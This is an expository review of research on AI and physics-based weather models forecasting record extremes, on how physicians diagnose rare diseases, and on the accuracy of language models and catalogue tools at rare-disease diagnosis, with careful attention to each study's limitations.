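The ranking of the models on record heat and cold depends on the reference used to judge them. Following common practice, Zhang and colleagues had judged the AI models against ERA5, but HRES against its own estimate of the starting conditions. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020, on a coarser grid, and judged all the models against the same reference. For two-day forecasts of the heat and cold records in ERA5, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when ERA5 was the reference, but HRES had the smallest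 errors when its own estimate was the reference. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on record events with either reference.

Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. In a second test, they scored both the AI models and HRES against HRES's own estimates, and HRES did better, but that reference favours HRES. HRES also did better on measures that count false alarms as well as missed records. However, Van Velthoven and colleagues found that for temperature, the ranking on a measure of this kind also changes with the reference. The evidence for an AI weakness is therefore fairly good for wind but much less secure for temperature.

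The same AI models may also contain more information about extremes than their raw forecasts show. If a model reliably forecasts 38 °C before a day of 40 °C, a simple correction can make its forecast a good warning. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same kind of statistical correction to every model. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed at record-breaking thresholds. Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that this method fits and scores the correction on the same data, so the gain may be smaller for future records.

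### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Newer AI models avoid the averaging problem by producing an ensemble, a set of different forecasts that represent the range of likely weather. Forecasting centres have long produced ensembles with physics-based models by running them many times from slightly different starting conditions. If 5 out of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the estimated chance of a new record is 10%.

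*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts, compared with 9–21% for the AI ensembles. Three days ahead, the AI ensembles' probabilities for record heat also had errors 21% and 24% lower than the physics-based ensemble's on a standard score.

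A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share of completely missed records to 9–16%. Most of its misses therefore came from forecasts that were systematically too cool or too similar to one another, so those misses are weak evidence that the AI models represent extremes better. Even after the correction, the AI ensembles gave better probabilities for records.

The choice of reference also affects these results. ERA5 had 622,799 heat records in 2022 and HRES's estimates had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Against ERA5, the two AI ensembles largely lost their advantage, and on some measures they did worse than the physics-based ensemble. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles again gave better probabilities for records, by 7–19%, but about half of the station records were hotter than all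 of their forecasts, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

Wessel and colleagues defined records by the weather up to 2017, but the version of WeatherNext 2 that produced the 2022 forecasts had trained on data up to 2021, so some of the records may have been inside its training range. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by using data up to 2021 to define records. They tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, with a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms. Judged against ERA5, all four beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold. Their scores were 18–34% better for heat and 34–41% better for cold two days ahead, but only 2–10% better for heat and 9–17% better for cold ten days ahead. For wind, three of the four beat the physics-based ensemble, and the fourth, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, did clearly worse.

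The team then tested heat that exceeded the old record by more than two standard deviations of that month's yearly maximum. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles' advantage grew to 55–62%. This is weaker evidence against a cap than it looks, because only 28 such cases occurred, counting each grid cell and time separately, and the physics-based ensemble had predicted them about eight times too often. The AI ensembles gained almost entirely by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases themselves, three of the four AI ensembles did worse than the physics-based ensemble.

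Cold records gave the opposite result. There were 203 cases beyond the same margin, and all four AI ensembles did better than the physics-based ensemble on the cases that occurred. WeatherNext 2's average error score on them was about half that of the physics-based ensemble. This would be hard to explain if the AI ensembles' cold forecasts had a fixed cap at the training record.

Weather can also break a local record without leaving the training range. A temperature of 40 °C is extraordinary in London but common in Baghdad, and global training data include many such days. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that a new local record may resemble conditions from elsewhere, and that an unfamiliar state of the atmosphere need not break any record. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well, perhaps because the event resembled past extremes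 in other regions. This fits the cyclone experiment, in which strong storms in one ocean helped with forecasts in another.

The good results on records could therefore come from interpolation from distant places, and they don't show that AI models have learned physics that holds everywhere. Dumé (2026) reports in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* that in June 2026, before the two ensemble studies appeared, Zhang and his colleague Sebastian Engelke suspected ensemble models would have similar trouble with extrapolation. Wessel and colleagues do not rule this out; they found only that any such trouble does not currently make AI forecasts of record heat worse than the physics-based ensemble's. They suggest testing how much these forecasts depend on similar events in training by removing extreme events from the data and retraining the models, as Sun and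 colleagues did with FourCastNet.

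## How physicians diagnose rare diseases

Physicians also learn from examples, and they regularly face cases unlike any they have seen. *Meeting Patients’ Right to the Correct Diagnosis* puts the number of known rare diseases at 6,000–8,000, so no doctor can have treated them all. Psychologists have tested how doctors diagnose much as Dasgupta and colleagues tested networks, by controlling which cases a doctor sees first and measuring how those cases change the doctor's answer to a new one.

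### Two routes to a diagnosis

*What every teacher needs to know about clinical reasoning* (Eva, 2004) describes a 43-year-old woman who wakes up short of breath. Her chest hurts when she breathes deeply, she has coughed up some blood, and she has recently had a sore throat and a fever. A doctor can start from how common each disease is and adjust its probability for each finding in turn. The sore throat suggests pneumonia, for example, while the blood suggests a clot in the lung. Eva calls this analytic reasoning, a term that also covers working out which bodily mechanism could cause the findings. It is a form of pattern-based generalisation because it uses links between findings and diseases that hold for patients in general.

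A doctor can also diagnose a patient by recognising a similarity to an earlier one. Eva demonstrates this by printing the same case description twice, and on the second reading even someone with no medical training can suggest pneumonia or a clot. Eva calls this kind of recognition non-analytic reasoning, and it is a form of interpolation. It is fast, and doctors often don't know which earlier patient prompted the diagnosis.

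Many psychologists call the two routes System 2 (analytic) and System 1 (non-analytic). Caddick, Fraundorf and colleagues (2023) note in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* that the two probably lead to the same diagnosis much of the time, which makes it hard to tell which one a doctor used. Asking the doctor doesn't settle it, because people often can't report the real source of their decisions.

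### The influence of a single earlier case

In *Improvement in Medical Expertise Independent of Stable Knowledge*, Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1988) asked general practitioners to rate how typical photographs of skin disorders were. At least four weeks later, the same doctors diagnosed 32 photographs, half of them from the first session. The table gives their error rates.

| Photographs | Seen before | New |
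|---|---|---|
| Typical of the disorder | 31% | 46% |
| Atypical | 48% | 60% |

One earlier look cut errors by between a fifth and a third. However, the doctors might simply have remembered the pictures.

Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991), in *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task*, tested whether seeing one case helps doctors diagnose a different patient. General practitioners and residents (doctors training in a specialty) diagnosed skin disorders after seeing other cases. An earlier case that looked similar helped more than a dissimilar case of the same disease, so the benefit didn't come only from having the disease in mind. The doctors chose from a list that always included the right answer, so they couldn't fail just because they had forgotten the disease's name. Similar cases still helped after two weeks. They helped about as much when doctors had to argue for alternative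 diagnoses as when they gave a quick first impression, which suggests that careful thought doesn't remove the influence of memory.

Norman and Brooks (1997), in *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning*, estimate that similarity to one earlier case accounts for about 30% of diagnosis in dermatology. The experimenters had supplied the similar cases, so the figure doesn't show how often doctors rely on such cases in a clinic. The results suggest that seeing one patient with a rare disease helps a doctor mainly with later patients who look like that one.

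A resemblance to an earlier case can also mislead. *Influence of a Single Example on Subsequent Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Hatala, Norman and Brooks, 1999) tested 41 medical students and 27 residents on electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity). *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) describes how, during practice, half of the residents saw a tracing of a heart attack in a 55-year-old banker and the other half saw one from an 80-year-old woman. Everyone later saw a tracing from another 55-year-old banker, who had a different heart problem. The patient's age and job had no bearing on the diagnosis, but residents who had seen the first banker's tracing were more likely to misdiagnose the second banker. Across such cases, a misleading match cut the residents' accuracy from 46% to 23% but made no difference to the students' accuracy.

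The banker's job is a distractor, like the word "film" in the review experiment. The networks learned to rely on "film" from many reviews, but a single practice case was enough to mislead the residents. The researchers chose tracings with two plausible diagnoses, so the effect is probably smaller when the evidence is clear.

Two other experiments suggest that knowledge partly protects physicians from being misled. In *Impact of a clinical scenario on accuracy of electrocardiogram interpretation* (1999), a misleading patient history reduced accuracy by 25% for residents but only 5% for cardiologists. In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, 62 residents saw cases of certain diseases, then new cases that looked similar but had other causes. Residents who knew which findings distinguish the look-alikes wrongly diagnosed the earlier disease in an average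 of 0.35 out of four cases, compared with 0.97 for those who knew less.

Single cases also affect real practice. Caddick and colleagues cite a study of doctors who prescribed warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes but can cause bleeding. After one of their patients on warfarin bled severely, doctors were about 20% less likely to prescribe it to other patients who needed it, and this effect lasted at least a year.

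Another experiment by Norman and colleagues produced a result that doesn't fit simple interpolation. Residents misdiagnosed 44% of skin photographs and dermatologists only 14.5%, but typical cases accounted for about 40% of the errors in both groups, after adjusting for there being fewer typical cases. If experts improved just by storing more cases, they should have improved most on typical ones, which they see most often. The researchers suggest that context, such as a recent run of similar diagnoses, affects which stored cases come to mind, and that this causes errors on both easy and hard cases.

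### Combining memory with analysis

Whether a doctor should rely more on memory or on analysis seems to depend on experience. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman (2001), in *Coordination of Analytic and Similarity-Based Processing Strategies and Expertise in Dermatological Diagnosis*, found that early-stage medical students did better when they relied on similarity to earlier cases, especially on atypical cases. This is probably because an atypical case lacks some of the features on the textbook list, so a rule based on the list fails where a similar earlier case can still help. Residents did better when they analysed the features, but the experiment included only 12 students and no residents, so this comparison is between studies.

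Combining similarity to past cases with analysis of specific features seems to work better than using either alone. Eva describes an experiment in which psychology students learned to read electrocardiograms. Students who were free to trust feelings of similarity but also had to check specific features made more correct diagnoses than those told to do only one of these. Students who used analysis alone tended to notice so many features that they struggled to settle on one diagnosis.

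In *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, Bass, Geddes and colleagues (2013) asked nine kidney specialists and six residents to give a first diagnosis in ten cases and then analyse it. The specialists' accuracy rose from 31.1% to 65.6%, and the residents' from 40% to 70%. But the doctors also received more information about each patient between the two answers, and no comparison group received it without instructions to analyse, so the results don't show how much the analysis itself contributed. The doctors were willing to abandon a wrong first guess, since 96% of the changes between right and wrong answers went from wrong to right.

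Memory also affects how people apply rules. Young (2009), in *The Role Of Familiarity Of Context And Features*, taught novices simplified rules for psychiatric diagnoses and then gave them cases that fitted two diagnoses equally well. The novices favoured the diagnosis whose symptoms were described in words they had met during training. A rule may mention "crushing chest pain" when a patient says his chest feels as if it were in a vise. Someone applying the rule has to recognise these as the same symptom, and earlier examples help. Irrelevant details about a patient's identity also swayed the novices. Young concludes that similarity is part of rule use, so the two routes are less separate than psychologists had suggested.

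Most of these experiments come from one research group at McMaster University in Canada, and many had few participants. They are good evidence that earlier cases influence doctors, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect in practice.

### Horses and zebras

Medical teachers tell students to think of horses, not zebras, when they hear hoofbeats. This advice applies Bayes' theorem, which combines how common each disease is with how often it produces the patient's findings.

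Suppose a patient has a set of findings that occurs in 90% of people with a rare disease and 5% of people with a common one. The table shows how many people in a population of one million have each disease and the findings.

| | Rare disease | Common disease |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 200 |
| People with the disease | 20 | 5,000 |
| Share of them with the findings | 90% | 5% |
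| People with the disease and the findings | 18 | 250 |

The findings are 18 times as frequent in the rare disease, but the common disease is 250 times as common. If the patient must have one of the two, the probability of the rare one is therefore 18 ÷ (18 + 250), or about 7%. A doctor who considers only how well the findings fit will greatly overestimate this probability, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect.

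A positive result on a further test would make the rare disease more likely than the common one only if that result is more than 250 ÷ 18, or about 14, times as frequent in the rare disease as in the common one. The next table compares three possible tests.

| Positive in the rare disease | Positive in the common disease | Chance of the rare disease after a positive result | After a negative result |
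|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 18% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 5% | 56% | 0.8% |
| 95% | 1% | 87% | 0.4% |

These figures assume that, among people with the same disease, the test result is unrelated to the earlier findings. A test that measures the same thing as those findings adds much less. If the earlier findings were signs of inflammation, another general test for inflammation would barely help distinguish the two diseases.

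The exemplar formula takes base rates into account because it counts every stored case, but an individual doctor remembers too few cases for this to work well. Among 2,000 typical patients, about ten will have the common disease, but there is only about a 4% chance that even one has the rare disease. Judging from these patients alone, the doctor would usually conclude that the rare disease never happens, although about one in 15 patients with these findings has it. A one-in-15 chance may well justify a test if the disease is dangerous and treatable.

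The advice about horses is also less reliable when many rare diseases cause the same findings. Suppose that 20 different rare diseases each have the same figures as the one above. Then 360 people in a million have the findings because of a rare disease, compared with 250 because of the common one. The common disease is still the best single guess, at 41%, while each rare disease has only a 3% chance. But the patient has a 59% chance of having one of the rare diseases, so a doctor who rules out each of them as too unlikely will be wrong about most of these patients.

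Some evidence suggests that doctors underestimate this long tail. *The logic of medical reasoning* reports that primary care doctors tend to overestimate how common their preferred diagnoses are, which makes them more likely to rule out rare ones too early. *Are rare diseases overlooked by medical education?* notes that people with rare diseases make up 6–8% of the population, yet only three-quarters of the Polish physicians surveyed said they had ever met such a patient. The others had almost certainly met some without realising it.

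### Missing rare things in images

Rarity can cause errors even when a doctor knows what to look for. In one laboratory experiment, described in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, people found about 93% of targets when half the images contained one, but only 70% when 1% did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists who screen for breast cancer miss it more often when it is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 X-rays with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital, slowly enough that only about 1% of the X-rays there showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer.

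| | Normal work (about 1% cancers) | Laboratory session (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

In the laboratory session, all six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. A lack of precedents therefore doesn't explain the misses. When the radiologists expected to find nothing, they probably needed more evidence before reporting a cancer or stopped searching sooner. However, they knew the laboratory session was an experiment, so expectation may not be the only reason for the difference.

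The frequency of each particular target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Radiologists face a similar problem, because some signs of cancer are much rarer than cancer itself.

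Some of these misses may be hasty answers. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people avoided many misses when they could correct their answers. But haste can't be the full explanation, since Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite an experiment in which making people wait before they answered did not remove the effect. In their own study, students searching for a rare letter T among Ls found more of the rare Ts when the researchers mixed in extra images that contained one. When there were two possible targets, T and O, the benefit for each depended on how often the extra images contained that letter. Practice at spotting one rare sign may therefore give physicians little help in spotting another that looks different.

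### Diagnosing a disease for the first time

A doctor who has never seen a disease cannot compare the patient with a remembered case, but may still be able to diagnose it by reasoning about how the body works. Suppose a patient has high blood pressure and low potassium. The hormone aldosterone can cause both, because it makes the kidneys retain sodium and lose potassium, so the doctor measures it. If the level is low, something else must be having the same effect on the kidneys. Eating a lot of liquorice can do this, and so can Liddle syndrome, a very rare inherited disorder in which the kidney's sodium channels are overactive. The doctor can then ask about liquorice and order a genetic test.

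Norman reports that experts mention disease mechanisms less often than novices do in ordinary cases. On very difficult kidney cases, however, specialists used them far more than novices and were much more successful. Knowing the mechanism can also make a disease easier to remember. In one experiment Norman describes, one group learned how likely each symptom was in various diseases, while another learned what caused the symptoms. Both groups diagnosed equally well at first, but after a week the group that had learned the causes was about 10% better.

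The doctor must first notice that the familiar diagnosis doesn't fit. Norman called how experts do this an unanswered question, and 18 years later Caddick and colleagues still found little research on it. In interviews for *Time to diagnosis for a rare disease*, many patients recalled that their doctors at first concentrated on the most likely cause. The researchers conclude that persistence and a fresh look at the symptoms over time are critical to a timely diagnosis.

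Doctors can read about a disease they have never seen, but textbooks tend to describe its typical form. According to *Visualizing the phenotype diversity*, this is one reason doctors misdiagnose patients with unusual forms of rare diseases.

The Undiagnosed Diseases Network in the United States accepts patients who have usually seen several specialists without getting a diagnosis. *Joint, multifaceted genomic analysis enables diagnosis of diverse, ultra-rare monogenic presentations* describes the process. A team reviews the patient's records and decides whether an evaluation might help. If so, the network examines the patient thoroughly in person and usually sequences the whole genomes of the patient and available relatives. *Prevalence of Individuals With Multiple Diagnosed Genetic Diseases* reports that the network diagnosed 766 of 2,799 patients (27.4%) between August 2017 and January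 2024.

*A review of multiple diagnostic approaches in the undiagnosed diseases network* examined 194 patients with inherited metabolic diseases. Doctors in the network needed to sequence the genome, or its protein-coding parts, to diagnose 84.5% of them. Clinical features alone were enough for only seven patients. Other doctors had already failed to diagnose these patients, so the figures are weak evidence of how physicians diagnose rare diseases with a recognisable appearance.

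Even when a patient's symptoms resemble no one else's, sequencing may find a gene variant that researchers have already linked to a disease. This won't work if nobody has described the disease yet. However, *Meeting Patients’ Right to the Correct Diagnosis* counts 250–280 newly described diseases a year, so a case that can't be solved today may be solvable later from the same data. Among the network's patients with more than one genetic disease, 20 had been sequenced before they joined. The original analysis had found a relevant variant in only two of them, but a new analysis found variants in 19.

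### How far the comparison with learned systems goes

Doctors and learned systems share several weaknesses. Irrelevant features can lead both to a wrong diagnosis, as with the banker's job, and many common cases can outweigh a rare one. Both can also fail to use what they have learned. The radiologists missed cancers they could recognise, and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall facts it had stored. These similarities in behaviour don't show that the causes are the same. Researchers can test an explanation of a network's errors by switching off part of the network, but they can't test explanations of a radiologist's errors this way.

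Doctors acquire patterns differently from many learned systems. A medical student can learn from one textbook sentence that a disease causes low potassium, whereas a network trained only on labelled X-rays has to find every pattern in the images. The difference is much smaller for language models, because their training text includes textbooks and descriptions of mechanisms.

A doctor can also order a test to distinguish between two diseases that seem equally likely. A language model can at least suggest such a test, but an image classifier has to answer from the image it receives. Gathering more information matters most for new combinations of findings and for structurally new cases, where the record so far may not contain the decisive feature. Standard evaluations of learned systems that supply all the information at once don't measure the ability to seek it.

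Referral gives a patient access to another doctor's experience and changes the base rates. Suppose a specialist clinic sees one patient with the rare disease from the earlier example for every ten with the common one. A patient there with the same findings has a 64% chance of having the rare disease, instead of 7%. A system trained at the specialist clinic could therefore badly overestimate the probability of rare diseases in general practice, while one trained in general practice would underestimate it at the clinic. Developers can train a system to decline difficult cases, as Kang and colleagues did, but this helps the patient only if someone else takes over.

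Doctors also continue to learn from their patients. In *Transforming clinical reasoning*, Greengrass (2026) notes that developers usually train clinical AI tools on a fixed set of data and that the tools then don't change with use. Continued learning is an advantage only if the feedback is good. Caddick and colleagues point out that doctors often never find out what happened to a patient, and that some wrong diagnoses are never discovered. A doctor who misses a rare disease may then remember the case as an ordinary one and use it as a precedent for a later patient.

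## How well AI systems diagnose rare diseases

Most studies of AI and rare diseases report top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the system's first answer is the correct diagnosis. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies of language models and found an average of 43.3%. Results ranged from 19.3% to 82.0%, and the choice of test cases seems to explain much of the spread.

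### Why the results vary so much

The table compares four collections of test cases. In it, an ultra-rare disease is one that affects fewer than one person in a million. The last column covers only language models used without search tools, extra training or other help.

| Test collection | Ultra-rare share of diseases | Cases per disease | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Rare Disease List | 1.7% | 2.3 | 64.5% |
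| RareBench | 29.3% | 3.7 | 14.6–46.0% |
| MAC Medline | 30.1% | 1.0 | 16.2–19.7% |
| Phenopacket Store | 52.8% | 7.2–8.5 | 15.4–23.6% |

In the pooled analysis, systems averaged 52.0% on RareBench and 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store. Nguyen and colleagues link this gap to the larger share of ultra-rare diseases in the Phenopacket Store. The comparison exaggerates the effect, though, because two of the six RareBench results came from systems with outside help and neither of the two Phenopacket Store results did. The simple average of the other four RareBench results is about 44%, still twice the Phenopacket Store average.

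Rarity can't be the whole explanation. MAC Medline has almost the same share of ultra-rare diseases as RareBench, yet models did much worse on it. Its cases come from single case reports, which may describe more unusual patients. The prevalence figures are rough, since the researchers could find them for only about half of the diseases in the Phenopacket Store. They also chose this comparison after seeing the results.

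For 18 of the 19 results in the analysis, there was a high risk that the test cases were in the model's training data. A model trained on a patient's published case report can answer by recalling it, which is interpolation from an identical case and does not help it diagnose new patients. None of the studies tested a system prospectively, on new patients as they arrived at a clinic. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and more than half of the results come from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so the 43.3% is a poor guide to how well current models perform.

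*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 158 unpublished records from a Chinese hospital to reduce the risk that the models had seen the cases in training. The study tested seven models released between September 2024 and January 2025 on nine rare blood diseases. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, included the right diagnosis in a list of ten possibilities for 70.3% of patients.

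All seven models did badly on the same four diseases. Fewer publications discuss these four than most of the others, which fits the idea that a model has to learn each disease from text. But the records of patients with these four diseases also contained fewer telltale terms, and the models did very well on acquired haemophilia despite its small literature. The study can't separate the effect of having little training text from the effect of having few clues in the record.

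*Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Guo, 2026) compared AI diagnosis of a common disease, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), with that of a rare one, relapsing polychondritis, in which the immune system attacks cartilage around the body. Four Chinese models from around early 2025 (Doubao 1.5, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K1.5 and Leftdoctor GPT 3.5) each diagnosed 28 patients with each disease, first from the medical history and then with examination and test results.

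| Correct diagnoses, all four models together | COPD | Relapsing polychondritis |
|---|---|---|
| First choice, from the history | 88% | 21% |
| Final answer, with test results | 89% | 51% |

The extra information made little difference for the common disease but more than doubled accuracy on the rare one, where results ranged from 25% for Kimi to 79% for Doubao. In nine of the 61 errors that the researchers identified on the rare disease, a model identified signs of it but still gave a more common diagnosis. This resembles how the many common cases outweigh the few rare ones in the exemplar formula. More often, in 21 errors, the model failed to account for a finding that should have ruled out its answer, which is a failure to apply a pattern. With only one disease of each kind, the study provides little evidence about the effect of rarity itself, since relapsing polychondritis affects several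 organs and would be harder to recognise even if it were common.

### Diseases absent from the training set

The clearest evidence about unfamiliar diseases comes from MINT, a method that Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Integrated Knowledge Transfer to Large Language Models through Preference Optimization*, developed for rare genetic diseases. Many of these diseases give patients a characteristic face, which a text model cannot see. MINT tries to pass on what a network has learned from photographs:

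1. A network called GestaltMML, which had learned from facial photographs and written findings together, ranked about 528 diseases for each of 6,522 training cases.
2. The team used its ten likeliest diseases as a preferred answer and its ten least likely as a rejected answer. If the true diagnosis was not already first on the preferred list, they put it there.
3. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model from 2024, to favour the preferred list after reading only the patient's written findings, age, sex and ethnicity.

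The fine-tuning combines two penalties. One is the usual penalty for failing to predict the words of the preferred list. The other compares the two lists:

penalty = −ln(R ÷ (1 + R)), where R = odds of the preferred list ÷ odds of the rejected list

The odds of a list with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p). If the model gives the preferred list a probability of 20% and the rejected one 10%, their odds are 0.25 and 0.11, so the ratio R is 2.25 and the penalty is 0.37. If the rejected list's probability then falls to 2%, R rises to 12.25 and the penalty drops to 0.08. Because making the rejected list less likely reduces the penalty, the model learns which diseases to avoid as well as which to name.

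Top-1 accuracy on held-out cases from the same database rose from 1.1% to 43.5%. Wang and colleagues then tested the model on 5,980 clinical notes that software had written from structured descriptions of other patients. Of these notes, 1,638 concerned 72 diseases in the training set, and 4,342 concerned 396 diseases outside it.

The study compared MINT with several alternatives, all using the same small model. One was retrieval, which looks up documents when a question arrives and gives them to the model with the question. The documents came from two curated catalogues of diseases and their typical findings.

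| Version of the model | Diseases in training: top 1 | Diseases in training: top 10 | Absent diseases: top 1 | Absent diseases: top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 3.4% | 5.1% | 11.3% | 20.0% |
| Retrieval, no fine-tuning | 26.5% | 30.1% | 13.8% | 24.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14.7% | 46.4% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then preferences | 26.6% | 61.0% | 7.7% | 9.5% |
| MINT | 47.6% | 66.9% | 7.0% | 10.5% |

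MINT's accuracy was 47.6% on diseases it had trained on and 7.0% on those absent from its training. Without fine-tuning, the model did better on the absent diseases than on the rest, so they were not harder in general. Fine-tuning had made the model worse at diseases it could already diagnose in some cases, and the share of correct diagnoses in its top ten fell by about half. This was probably because 377 of the 396 absent diseases never appeared on any preferred or rejected list. The model had learned to choose from a few hundred names, which usually did not include the right one.

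Retrieval beat MINT by 6.8 percentage points on the absent diseases, but it beat the plain model by only 2.5. Most of its lead over MINT therefore came from fine-tuning, which had lowered MINT's accuracy by 4.3 points. Retrieval helped far more on the 72 diseases in the other group, raising accuracy from 3.4% to 26.5%. The retrieval version had no fine-tuning on either group, so something else about those diseases or their notes must have made them easier to look up.

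Which system is better depends on the patients. Average accuracy, weighted by the number of notes, is about 18% for MINT and 17% for retrieval, so a developer who saw only the averages might choose MINT. With these accuracies, retrieval is better when fewer than about 24% of patients have a disease from MINT's training set. A clinic that sees thousands of different rare diseases could easily be below that threshold.

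A pattern-based system could also show the drop from 47.6% to 7.0%, so the drop isn't proof of interpolation. Knowing which findings point to one syndrome doesn't reveal the name or findings of another, so a system using either strategy has to learn each disease separately, as in Feldman's theorem. A better test of which strategy a system uses would hold out unusual presentations of diseases that are in the training set.

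Wang and colleagues describe patients with Cornelia de Lange syndrome who had both general signs, such as excess hair, and more specific ones, such as joined eyebrows. The excess hair misled the model with ordinary fine-tuning, which ranked hypertrichosis, a condition of excess hair growth, first. MINT ranked the correct syndrome first. The researchers think it had learned to give more weight to the specific signs, which would be a more rule-like use of the findings. But they selected their examples and did not vary one finding at a time, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

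The experiment also has limits. The team counted a disease name as correct if its spelling was at least 80% similar to the true one, so an answer with the wrong subtype number could pass. With MINT, the larger Llama 3.1 8B reached only 17.0% on held-out cases from the original database, compared with 43.5% for the 3B model, so the size of the drop on absent diseases may not carry over to larger models.

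RareSeek, a fine-tuned model with 70 billion weights, showed a milder drop. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it scored 68.4% on records from the institution that supplied its training data and 39.2% on RareBench. The two sets differ in both record style and diseases, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from unfamiliar diseases.

### Matching a patient against a catalogue

Clinical geneticists had software for diagnosing rare diseases long before language models. Experts maintain catalogues of the typical findings in thousands of rare diseases, using a standard vocabulary, the Human Phenotype Ontology. A matching tool compares the patient's findings with every entry and ranks the diseases by how well they match. *A systematic assessment of large language models’ knowledge of rare diseases* (Groza, Marcello and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of scoring a match.

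The first gives more weight to findings that few diseases share:

information in a finding = −ln(number of diseases with the finding ÷ number of all diseases)

In a catalogue of 8,000 diseases, a finding that occurs in 2,000 of them has a value of 1.4, while one that occurs in eight has a value of 6.9. The vocabulary groups specific findings under broader terms, so near matches also count. If the patient has a hole between the upper chambers of the heart and an entry lists a hole between the lower ones, the tool uses the most informative term that covers both, such as "hole between heart chambers". If 400 diseases have that finding, the near match has a value of 3.0. The tool finds the best match for each of the patient's findings and averages the values, then does the same for each of the entry's findings. A patient and an entry that share the 6.9 finding and this near match would score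 about 5.

The second method, used by a tool called LIRICAL, relies on likelihood ratios. A finding that occurs in 80% of people with a disease and 2% of other patients multiplies the odds of that disease by 40. A finding that occurs in 50% and 10% multiplies them by 5. If the disease started as one of 8,000 equally likely candidates and the findings are independent, the two together raise its probability from about 0.01% to 2.4%. A typical patient has many more than two findings.

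Scoring by similarity resembles nearest-neighbour prediction, except that each stored item summarises a disease instead of recording one patient, which makes the item closer to a prototype than to an exemplar. The likelihood method applies general links between findings and diseases, so it is pattern-based generalisation, much like the analytic reasoning of physicians. Neither method needs an earlier patient with the disease, and curators can add a disease as soon as someone has described it. However, the tools cannot identify a disease that is missing from the catalogue, and they will perform poorly when a patient has few of the listed findings.

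Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, compared seven language models with Exomiser, a widely used tool of this kind. They took 5,213 published cases covering 378 genetic diseases and turned each patient's list of findings into a prompt. Exomiser received the same findings, with its genome analysis switched off. Software, rather than a human judge, then matched every proposed disease name to a standard list and accepted a general name, such as a syndrome without its numbered subtype.

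| System | Version from | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser | 2024 | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Meditron3-70B (medical model) | July 2024 | 19% | 28% | 31% |
| Medfound-176B (medical model) | November 2024 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The other general models, GPT-4o, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did better than Meditron3 but worse than o1-preview. The seventh model was Meditron-70B, from December 2023. Exomiser performed best whether patients had few findings or many.

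Several of the researchers helped to develop Exomiser, and parts of the test suit it. The cases were lists of terms in the vocabulary that Exomiser uses, whereas a language model might have benefited from the original narrative. Curators also use published reports to write catalogue entries, so some test patients may have contributed to the entries that matched them. But the language models could have been trained on the same reports, and they still did worse. The result is good evidence about models from 2023 to early 2025, but the field has advanced a lot since then.

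Groza and colleagues found that language models contain more information about rare diseases than their diagnoses suggest. They asked six models, including GPT-4o from 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, to list the typical findings of 10,892 rare diseases. The median overlap with the experts' lists was below 0.10 for every model, where 1 would be a perfect match. If a model lists ten findings and the experts list 15, with two in common, the overlap is 2 ÷ 23, or 0.09.

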